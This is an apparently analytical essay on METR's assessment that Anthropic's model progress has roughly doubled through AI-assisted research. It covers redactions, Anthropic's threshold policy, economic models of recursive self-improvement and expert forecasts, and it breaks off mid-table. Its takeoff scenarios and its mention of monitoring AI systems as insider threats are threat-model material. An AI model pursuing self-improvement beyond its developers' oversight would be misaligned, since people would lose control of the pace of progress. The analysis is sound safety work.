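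The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held around 15 interviews with key staff, on a range of topics that left out the most sensitive ones. Zvi quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- records of how efficiently Anthropic trained and ran its models over time
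- the computing power used for training in different areas
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- code counts, spending on AI agents, and surveys of staff productivity
- forecasts for a future model.

Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR believes that nobody at the company knows more about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help was valuable, but it made METR dependent on what two employees thought relevant. METR calls its "pipeline of information" "relatively narrow", and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic denied a small number of data requests. Brinsa adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides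 its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report without METR's agreement. As with the review published the same day, METR could disclose that material was missing and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic left the main conclusions of METR's roughly 100-page submission intact, but removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing the removed information.

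### A steeper line

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the estimated rate, a year brings about as much progress as 23 months did before.

Three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, help to set the later slope. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Including them makes the result depend less on the jump at Mythos Preview. The new ratio is close to the 1.86 that Anthropic reported in April with the break at Opus 4.5, so adding half a year of later models has barely changed it.

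The unreleased model had no release date, so METR placed it on the timeline at the day when most Anthropic employees could start using it, Brinsa reports. This is sensible as long as the released models are dated the same way, since mixing the two kinds of date would exaggerate the later slope.

METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Rodriguez says almost every version gave a figure of around 2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the full range as 1.1 to 2.9, so at least one defensible version showed hardly any acceleration.

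When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, or that the competitors may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. In the second case, Anthropic's own earlier models would be the better comparison.

Epoch AI's public scores suggest that catching up played some part. Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below the industry trend when it came out, and Mythos Preview was about 1 point above it. If Anthropic used to gain 15 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 means 13 or 14 extra points in the past year. That 5-point shift could account for over a third of them, and without it the ratio would be about 1.6. This estimate is rough because a point on Epoch AI's index isn't quite equivalent to a point on Anthropic's. Rodriguez also mentions the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who used public data to test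 whether the comparison with other companies undermines METR's result. He expected it to, but ended up convinced that METR was right.

Overall, METR judges that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it allows for problems that no statistical interval covers, such as an unrepresentative index. Most of the METR staff on the project share this judgement, though they still disagree about parts of it.

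### Causes other than AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute than it used to, but that alone doesn't make the line steeper. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, a company that quadruples its compute each year gains the same number of points from it each year. That gain gets bigger only if compute starts to grow faster, and METR saw the figures that would show this. However, METR's statement doesn't cover the chips used for experiments, and adding more of those could speed up research without changing the growth of training compute.

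The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the scores still partly reflect compute. Allowing for the one-off jump from Mythos's much larger training run lowers the ratio to 1.4. Ord and METR could both be right, because compute can grow at a steady average rate over several years but arrive in large steps.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the analysis that Anthropic didn't redact. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But readers can't see that evidence, so the reply answers Ord only if they trust METR's interpretation of it. Without that evidence, 1.4 is about as well supported as 1.9.

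Rodriguez lists three more possible causes: a hiring spree, a large amount of new data, and a research breakthrough. She reports that any of them may have started the acceleration, but that they can't explain why it has lasted. This is reasonable for new data, which might improve a model or two before its effect runs out. It is less convincing for a breakthrough, because the record capability score kept rising unusually fast for two years after reasoning models appeared in 2024. Faster hiring could also last. METR had Anthropic's headcount and records of who had contributed to which advances, so it could test these explanations much better than an outsider can.

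### Four fifths of the increase

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, and stresses that the figure is very uncertain. If Anthropic used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 30, AI would account for 12 of the 15 extra points. Without AI, the company would now gain 18 points a year, so AI would be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast (30/18).

That is a large effect. After the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, Greenblatt and Todd had each estimated that AI was multiplying the pace of overall progress by about 1.2. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong about how much progress would speed up this year.

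METR doesn't think AI was the main cause of the speed-up from the start, and says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic agreed in its August Risk Report. The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed its models had since become "a key factor" in keeping the pace up.

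Suppose that in late 2025 a new training method added 12 extra points a year to the index and AI added 3, and that a year later the method added 3 and AI added 12. The index would have risen at the same rate throughout, even though AI's share of the acceleration went from 20% to 80%. No one could detect this change from the scores, so METR must have based its 80% figure mostly on other evidence.

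Some of this other evidence is public, including statements by Anthropic's researchers that AI has greatly sped up work in their areas. One told METR that the company had found very promising directions only because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which ones worked. This is more informative than a general claim of faster work because it describes how AI could affect which ideas researchers find, as well as how quickly they write code. One remark can't show how often this happens.

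Rodriguez also mentions that the speed-up seems to start in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But a model released that autumn had been developed mostly with older tools, so Claude's new ability can't explain a sudden rise in scores at the same time. The timing fits METR's account better if AI's contribution started small and grew.

AI's role seems to have grown since then, judging by the rise in AI-led work on Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Staff told METR that AI still mostly helps people with their work, although researchers described "signs of life" of AI making important contributions on its own. So if AI causes most of the acceleration, it does so mainly by making people faster.

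### The 12-fold answers on Slack

Staff rated themselves far more highly than METR rated the company. In informal polls on Slack, users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express gives this as the average and says it was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes 12 as the upper end of the answers.

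METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and making individuals faster is not the same as making the whole company faster.

Greenblatt's formula, which converts researchers' productivity into overall progress, shows how little can be concluded from the polls. If AI made all research labour 12 times as productive, overall progress would be about 2.9 times as fast as without AI. With the earlier figure of about 6, it would be 2.1 times as fast. METR's estimates imply that progress is about 1.7 times as fast, which would require research labour to be only 3.5 times as productive. Staff could therefore be overstating their productivity by a factor of more than three without contradicting METR.

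METR says the interviews and surveys are "consistent with" AI doubling the pace of progress, but they would also be consistent with a considerably smaller effect. The increase from 6 to 12 may be more informative if the same kind of people answered the same question both times, because a constant tendency to exaggerate would cancel out. Even then, people might exaggerate more as they delegate more work to agents.

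### Bottlenecks in the next year

METR looked for anything that might stop further progress within 12 months and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithmic progress, training compute, computing power for experiments, or data. It concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, and Rodriguez reports that METR can't rule out progress becoming much faster within six months.

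METR has little confidence in this part of its assessment. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and more information might have changed it again. METR may also have missed important bottlenecks. Anthropic removed the details, so nobody else can check whether METR overlooked something.

The four inputs on METR's public list don't include human attention, although Anthropic had already called human code review a bottleneck. If agents produce ten times as many results, the time people need to check them could limit progress even with plenty of chips and data. METR's interviews may have covered this.

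The next table separates what METR measured from what it judged.

| Finding | Figure | What kind of finding it is | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of AECI scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Measured | Rough comparisons with public scores |
| The same ratio under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Measured | Very little |
| The same ratio with all developers' models | 1.4 times | Measured | Much of it, with public scores |
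| Staff productivity in Slack polls | About 12 times | A count of opinions | Nothing |
| Faster growth in training compute as a cause | Ruled out | Confident judgement from internal figures | Only rough outside estimates |
| Current pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | Judgement | The part based on scores |
| AI's share of the acceleration | About 80% | Guess | Very little |
| Bottlenecks within 12 months | None found | Judgement with low confidence | Very little |

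### METR's own doubts

METR lists several reasons it could be overstating the acceleration. One is that AECI concentrates on tasks with easily verified answers. Salvaggio considers this a serious limit, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models for exactly these tasks. Stronger results in coding and maths don't show that models are getting better at the other things they would need to improve themselves. If Anthropic has focused more of its training on checkable tasks since 2025, the index would rise faster even if the models' other abilities improved at the same pace as before.

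Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was a quarter higher than the pace measured by the index, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5, and part of the doubling was a recovery from a slow period. AI's contribution in points would not necessarily be smaller, but it would be added to a faster normal pace.

The figure could also be too low. Some growth rates had increased again shortly before the assessment ended, and an average over the past year would not fully reflect this. AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. For example, growth in maths benchmark scores has hardly sped up, although AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so they may no longer measure all of the latest models' improvement.

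Publishing everything would not have removed these doubts. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders with the full report might have reached a different conclusion. METR accepts that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

### The dispute over the redactions

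McCandlish defended the redactions in the statement he posted on the day of publication. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, according to ETV Bharat, and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He thinks Anthropic made the right choice but is still weighing the pros and cons.

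The roadmap argument is a good reason to hide specific methods, since a competitor could within weeks copy a more efficient way of using agents. It is a weaker reason to hide summary figures, such as how much algorithmic efficiency improved in a year, though such a figure might still reveal that a large gain is possible and encourage rivals to look for it. The safety and commercial reasons favour the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which one led to a particular redaction.

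Zvi credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation, though he would have preferred fewer redactions. He also endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for the full report. If lawmakers kept the report confidential, they could judge the evidence without giving it to competitors. This arrangement would address the safety part of McCandlish's argument better than limiting the choice to full publication or none.

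The conclusions didn't surprise Zvi. People at AI companies had been warning about this kind of acceleration for months, and he thinks others, including METR's own team, should have believed them sooner. He thinks METR is implying that it saw a stronger case than it could publish. If METR did start out doubtful, its change of mind is some evidence that the unpublished material is persuasive, because METR had no obvious reason to want this answer.

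Salvaggio is more suspicious of METR's position. He calls it an independent organisation "with close ties to the industry it monitors" and says that Anthropic commissioned the report. Anthropic invited METR, but METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also disclosed a personal conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic before or during the project and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

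METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, though it complained about these ones quite openly.

Salvaggio also notes that Anthropic planned to go public about two weeks after the report came out, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. He doesn't argue that the sale influenced the findings. Investors might well like to hear that a company's AI is doubling its pace, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to let that conclusion through while hiding how it was done. But the same conclusion suggested that Anthropic's August statement had understated the acceleration, and it raised the question of whether the company had met its own safety threshold. McCandlish says the process began earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating.

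### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold by October

Cotra, whom Zvi quotes, compared METR's assessment with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had crossed its threshold. Whether it has depends on the baseline, and the current policy has two. According to Zinner, the policy compares today's pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress the company has seen without such help.

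METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period counts as the fastest extended progress without AI, Anthropic has roughly reached the threshold. But METR thinks other causes have also sped Anthropic up, so its current pace is only about 1.7 times what it would now be without AI. With AI's share of the acceleration still at 80%, Anthropic would have to progress about 2.7 times as fast as in the earlier period to double the pace expected without AI. That is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so METR's figures neither establish Cotra's reading nor rule it out.

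The policy also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that a continuation of the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. METR's 80% figure and its failure to find bottlenecks both suggest that these conditions are met. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. A model would also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, but the company doesn't think its models are close to that.

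For the models of July, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that they had not crossed the threshold, even though METR considers it plausible that they had. No such count exists for October, but Anthropic has since given an answer of its own. It appeared in the documents for the share sale, which the company revised twice:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
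|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

In the last version, Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had seen from current ones. One day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The system card's statement concerns only one model, so it doesn't contradict a decision based on where the company's research is heading.

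An expected doubling is a reasonable trigger for a warning. Benchmark scores reflect faster research only after it has produced better models, so a company that waits for them will act late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than scores, and the material Anthropic removed includes the forecasts METR saw for future models. Anthropic didn't tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

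Under the policy, monitoring at this stage is to include using AI to watch for insider threats from both people and AI systems. On 10 November, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow. McCandlish had promised the company's own analysis within weeks. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest entry was still the August Risk Report.

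## Whether the loop could sustain itself

The development loop sustains itself only if each improvement in AI leads to at least as much improvement in the next round. METR found that Anthropic may be improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic may still need more staff, chips and data to keep up that pace.

Suppose one unit of improvement causes r more units in the next round, r² in the round after that, and so on. If r is below one, the total is 1/(1 − r) units.

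| Feedback strength r | Gains in the next three rounds | Total, with the original unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 | 10 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | No limit |

In the table, an r of 0.5 doubles the speed of progress. An observed doubling implies that r is 0.5 only if AI caused all of it and r has stayed the same for many rounds. Suppose a company adopts a coding agent that immediately doubles its research output. Progress doubles in speed, but if the next agent is no more useful, r is now zero, and the pace falls back as the easier ideas run out. Conversely, r may have just passed one while the speed-up is still too small to notice.

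### The links in the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the loop to examine whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stopped growing. This requires an r above one. At exactly one, AI would keep improving by the same percentage each year. The paper came out seven weeks before METR's assessment, and two of the nine economists who wrote it work at METR.

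Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which research at Anthropic is plausibly close to full automation by the end of 2027. Even if that is right, r could be below one, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. The training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine a model's capability. More capable AI adds to research effort, which combines human researchers, AI agents and the chips for experiments. Research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, which completes the loop.

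The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. The feedback strength is the product of three elasticities:

r = return to research × research effort's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency

| Link | Meaning | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research | How much efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1% | About 1% | Efficiency, staff and chips have all roughly tripled each year |
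| Capability's response to efficiency | How much capability rises when methods improve | About 4.5 ECI points for each doubling of efficiency | Scores of models that used different amounts of training compute |
| Research effort's response to capability | How much more research gets done when AI improves | Unknown, but r reaches one at roughly 15% per ECI point | Mostly staff estimates of their own productivity |

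The return to research already accounts for good ideas getting harder to find. Developers have had to triple their research effort every year to keep tripling efficiency. If good ideas were as easy to find as ever, a constant effort would keep improving efficiency by the same percentage each year.

Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by about 4.5 points. If that gain doubles research effort, efficiency eventually doubles again, and r is 1. If doubling research effort takes a 9-point gain, r is 0.5.

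Cunningham and colleagues estimated the current strength of the feedback by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear uplift at the start of this period and a 4-fold uplift at the end, the figure from Anthropic's poll. A 4-fold rise over 16 points is one doubling every 8 points, so r is 4.5/8, or about 0.56. Research effort would have grown by about 9% per point, well short of 15%. They conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

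The 9% is an average over 16 points, but the next round depends on how much the next few points raise productivity. Suppose productivity rose to 1.3 times its original level over the first 10 points, then to 4 times its original level over the last 6. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last 6 points would have raised productivity by 21%, which puts r at about 1.2.

Some evidence suggests that AI's help has grown in this uneven way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by Claude models, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In a separate note, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

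### The number nobody has measured

Of the three values, the response of research effort to capability has by far the weakest support. The 4-fold uplift is probably too high, and it describes the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. The poll also asked about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

Greenblatt's formula accounts for the other inputs by including the chips available for experiments. The next table applies it to three estimates of uplift, keeping the 16 points and the other two elasticities from Cunningham and colleagues.

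| Uplift in research labour | Rise in research effort | r | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, counted in full | 4 times | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 4, with chips held fixed | 2.1 times | 0.31 | 3.2 times |
| 2.5, Kwa's central estimate | 1.7 times | 0.20 | 5 times |
| 1.55, Greenblatt's estimate | 1.3 times | 0.10 | 10 times |

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2. The last two rows happen to cover the same range, so his estimate is reasonable for someone who doubts the 4-fold figure. But his estimate depends on how much research a better model adds, the input with the least evidence.

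Much of Naam's other evidence concerns autonomy. He points to the 15-minute horizon he calculated for OpenAI's research tasks and to the lack of any fully autonomous work in Anthropic's index. This is good evidence that AI can't yet run the loop without people, but weaker evidence about r, because an assistant that always needs supervision could still help people build a much better assistant. Naam says that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

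Spending is another way to estimate the missing number. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI agents indicates how much they contribute. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, which compares the value of a more capable model with the value of running more copies of the same model. Even with a factor of 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on agents for r to reach one. If it spent a tenth, r would be between 0.1 and 0.2.

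No company publishes this share. OpenAI's 100-fold rise means coding agents used at most 1% of its research compute at the start of those six months, so the share may have been tiny until recently. The factor of 0.15 to 0.3 comes from a 2023 study and may be out of date.

### Harder research and scarce chips

The return to research is also uncertain, because estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves range from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year. If the true rate were 10-fold and research inputs still tripled each year, the return would be 2.1, and with the 4-fold uplift r would be about 1.2 instead of 0.56.

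But 10-fold growth in efficiency is hard to reconcile with the other values. Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. Together with a 10-fold gain in efficiency, that should have raised the record ECI score by about 25 points a year, but the record has risen by only about 14. With a 3-fold gain, the expected rise is about 17 points, which is much closer.

AI can also make researchers faster without giving them more chips for their experiments. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs took the rest. In Greenblatt's formula, each tenfold increase in labour multiplies the output from the same chips by 3.5, however much labour has already grown.

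The loop weakens if labour is a poor substitute for chips. Demirer and colleagues found a comparable case in software, where AI was a poor substitute for human effort. An attempt to measure how well labour can replace chips in AI research was inconclusive.

Some better methods may also be useful only with more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year for frontier models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers might keep finding methods that need more compute than anyone has. But developers may have found mostly large-scale methods because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed supply, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a smaller scale.

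AI might also run out of easy improvements in the areas where it helps most. A kernel that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, AI agents quickly found inexpensive improvements, but spending more than a few thousand dollars brought little further gain. The Decoder compares this with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the same code. METR had not tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which may keep improving the code for longer.

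### What reaches the next model

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition but separates the help AI could give from the help that reaches its successor:

r = closure × gain / hardening

Gain is how much a more capable AI would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. Closure is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, integration, training and deployment. Hardening is how quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises.

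With a gain of 3, a hardening of 2 and a closure of 0.5, r is 0.75. If the company then cleared its code review backlog and raised closure to 0.8, r would be 1.2 even though its AI was no more capable. Closure is different from autonomy, because it can be high when staff quickly check and use the AI's results, and it is low when an autonomous agent's results keep failing evaluation.

In the simplest version of the model, adding staff and chips speeds up progress without changing r, so a company could double its pace this way without getting any closer to a self-sustaining loop.

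Burtsev ran several scenarios that differed only in the gain. He assumed that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, would take 24 years without feedback. Superintelligence (ASI) is a much higher level on the same scale. The values of r in the table follow from his formula.

| Scenario | Highest r | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
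| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the gain, closure and hardening for illustration, so the years are not forecasts. But the scenarios show that feedback can matter a great deal without sustaining itself. In the smooth scaling scenario, r never exceeds 0.18, which is within Naam's range, and ASI still arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback.

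Little changes when r passes one. Over four further rounds, one unit of improvement grows to a total of about 4.5 units if r is 0.95 and about 5.5 if r is 1.05. The difference becomes large only over many rounds, and r may not stay above one for that long. In the weak scenario, r starts at 0.75, rises slightly above one for a while, and falls below one again well before AGI because research keeps getting harder. A scientific breakthrough could open up new improvements and raise r again.

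The length of a round limits how fast the gains can build up. If r is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next generation of AI researchers, the effect of an extra gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year (1.5 × 1.5), however many chips the company adds. With three-month rounds, it could grow about 5-fold. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that capability can't grow towards infinity in a finite time unless this delay rapidly shrinks towards zero, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

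Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an internal feedback strength of 0.7, and each unit of improvement at one causes another 0.4 units at the other. Neither loop would sustain itself alone, but together they would, because their combined strength is 1.1. A study of either company alone would miss this. McCandlish's main defence of the redactions in METR's report is that publishing Anthropic's methods could speed up its rivals, which is in effect an argument for limiting how much one company's improvements add to another's.

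### The models after METR's finding

METR's central estimates imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the loop had settled at a constant strength, r would be 0.4. If AI's share stays at 80%, METR's full range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, gives an r between about 0.2 and 0.5.

These values are compatible with the 0.56 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' figures, which probably overstate the uplift. They fit less well with Naam's range, because with an r of 0.2, AI would make progress only 1.25 times as fast in the long run. Naam could still be right if Anthropic is temporarily above its long-run pace, like the company that had just adopted a coding agent, or if AI accounts for much less of the acceleration than METR guesses.

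However, this calculation can't show that r is below one. The formula assumes that the loop settles down, which never happens if r is one or more, so it gives a value below one for any speed-up, however large.

A better test is how much each new model adds to research. For r to reach one, research effort has to double about every 4.5 points. In Slack polls, Anthropic staff reported that within a few months their productivity had risen from about 6 to about 12 times what it would be without AI. If that took three months and Anthropic was gaining about 28 points a year, productivity doubled over 7 points. This puts r at 0.64 if research effort doubled along with productivity, and about 0.35 if the supply of chips for experiments stayed the same. The polls are very weak evidence, but even at face value they put r below one.

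Tadepalli (2026), the economist who had earlier become convinced that METR's comparison held, argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR gives AI too much credit. He points out that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test their extra ideas. He calculates that accounting for these chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. AI would then make Anthropic's progress at most about 1.3 times as fast, and r would be 0.25 or less, much closer to Naam's range. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that other sceptics also credited spending on compute, which they said was growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

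How much of an increase in research output to credit to AI depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose AI doubles the productivity of researchers and the company doubles its number of chips in response. By Greenblatt's formula, if the number of chips had stayed the same, AI would have produced just under half of the increase. But if the company would not have bought the extra chips without AI, the whole increase depended on AI.

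In that case, the extra chips are part of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same kind of feedback through revenue, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. They left it out of their calibration, partly because they expect it to work more slowly. If it added 0.5 to a core strength of 0.56, the total would pass one. Nobody knows whether it adds that much. AI companies have so far paid for much of their growth with investors' money, which depends on what investors expect from future models.

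## What expert panels and review reports conclude

Nobody has measured how much more research a better model makes possible, so people who disagree about the development loop often rely on judgement. To gather these judgements, some researchers ask expert panels for probabilities. Others interview specialists at length, or review the published evidence and write a joint conclusion.

### Turning opinions into forecasts

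A usable survey question fixes a measure, a threshold and a date, so that people can check the answer later. If a survey asks only "Will AI research speed up dramatically?", two people can both answer yes and expect very different things. Organisers usually report the median, which a few extreme answers hardly affect. They should also report the spread, because a median probability of 20% can come from a panel that agrees or from one whose answers run from 1% to 80%.

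Many panels pair AI specialists with "superforecasters", people who finished in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament or did very well on a public forecasting site. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research in which superforecasters stayed accurate for several years, but the questions were about geopolitics, so their skill may not carry over to AI.

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person always says 20%, another always says 8%, and the events happen 20% of the time. Over many questions, the first person averages 0.160 and the second 0.174. Detecting such a small difference takes many questions, and the first dramatic acceleration of AI research would provide only one.

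Some forecasting questions have no agreed measure, so organisers let a future panel decide the answer. These forecasts are easy to misread. If panelists expect 30% of their colleagues to say in 2030 that progress was rapid, they may be sure that opinion will be split, or may see a 30% chance that everyone will say so. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* because it had blurred this distinction.

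### A threefold acceleration before 2029

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from August 2025, reports a pilot study with the institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. Anthropic's 2024 policy used the same baseline but set its threshold at a twofold acceleration. Anthropic roughly estimated the baseline growth at 35-fold a year, so a threefold acceleration would mean that effective compute grew by a factor of nearly two billion in two years.

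| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats people at month-long, open-ended research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling in a year | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

METR concludes that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. This is mainly because the superforecasters would change their forecasts, since the experts' median hardly changed when they assumed that AI would manage such projects. A person who gave the experts' median answer both with and without that assumption would either be nearly certain already that AI will manage such projects or think that it makes little difference to the pace of progress. But the two medians can reflect different people's answers, and with eight experts,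 one change of mind can shift the median by several points.

Even a threefold acceleration wouldn't lead the experts and superforecasters to agree on the extreme events. The experts generally took such an acceleration to imply human-level AI, while many superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit its effects.

METR calls the results only suggestive. Some participants may have understood "threefold" differently, and answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. METR later found a doubling at Anthropic, but that doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because it concerns one company and a different measure.

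### What 25 researchers said

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 AI experts. All but two were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion, or at least to speculate about one, as something that would naturally follow from automation, and those two disliked the term. Sixteen of the interviews also contain technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Semafor described the findings less cautiously, reporting that 23 of the 25 thought automated research might set off an intelligence explosion.

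Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, a firmer result than the other headline figure. Many thought automated research would amplify every other risk and leave institutions too little time to adapt.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. They found candidates through papers on self-improvement, conference workshops, and personal contacts and recommendations. Eleven of the interviewees worked or had worked at frontier companies and nine were academics. People who don't take the subject seriously are less likely to spend an hour discussing it, so 20 out of 25 is weak evidence of what share of all AI researchers would agree. Field and colleagues don't claim to have found a consensus.

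The counts also depend on how the conversations were categorized. Claude categorized them for several of the questions, and a single author devised the themes for the rest of the analysis. In the abstract, 17 of 25 people expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research models for internal use. In the results section, only half of the 20 people with a clear answer expected this, and another six gave mixed answers.

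The reasons participants gave are the more useful part of the interviews. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues later saw much the same weakness in agents that ran hundreds of experiments, many of them poorly chosen.

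### The panel's time horizons

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, which included questions about METR's 80% time horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching 8 hours |
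|---|---|---|
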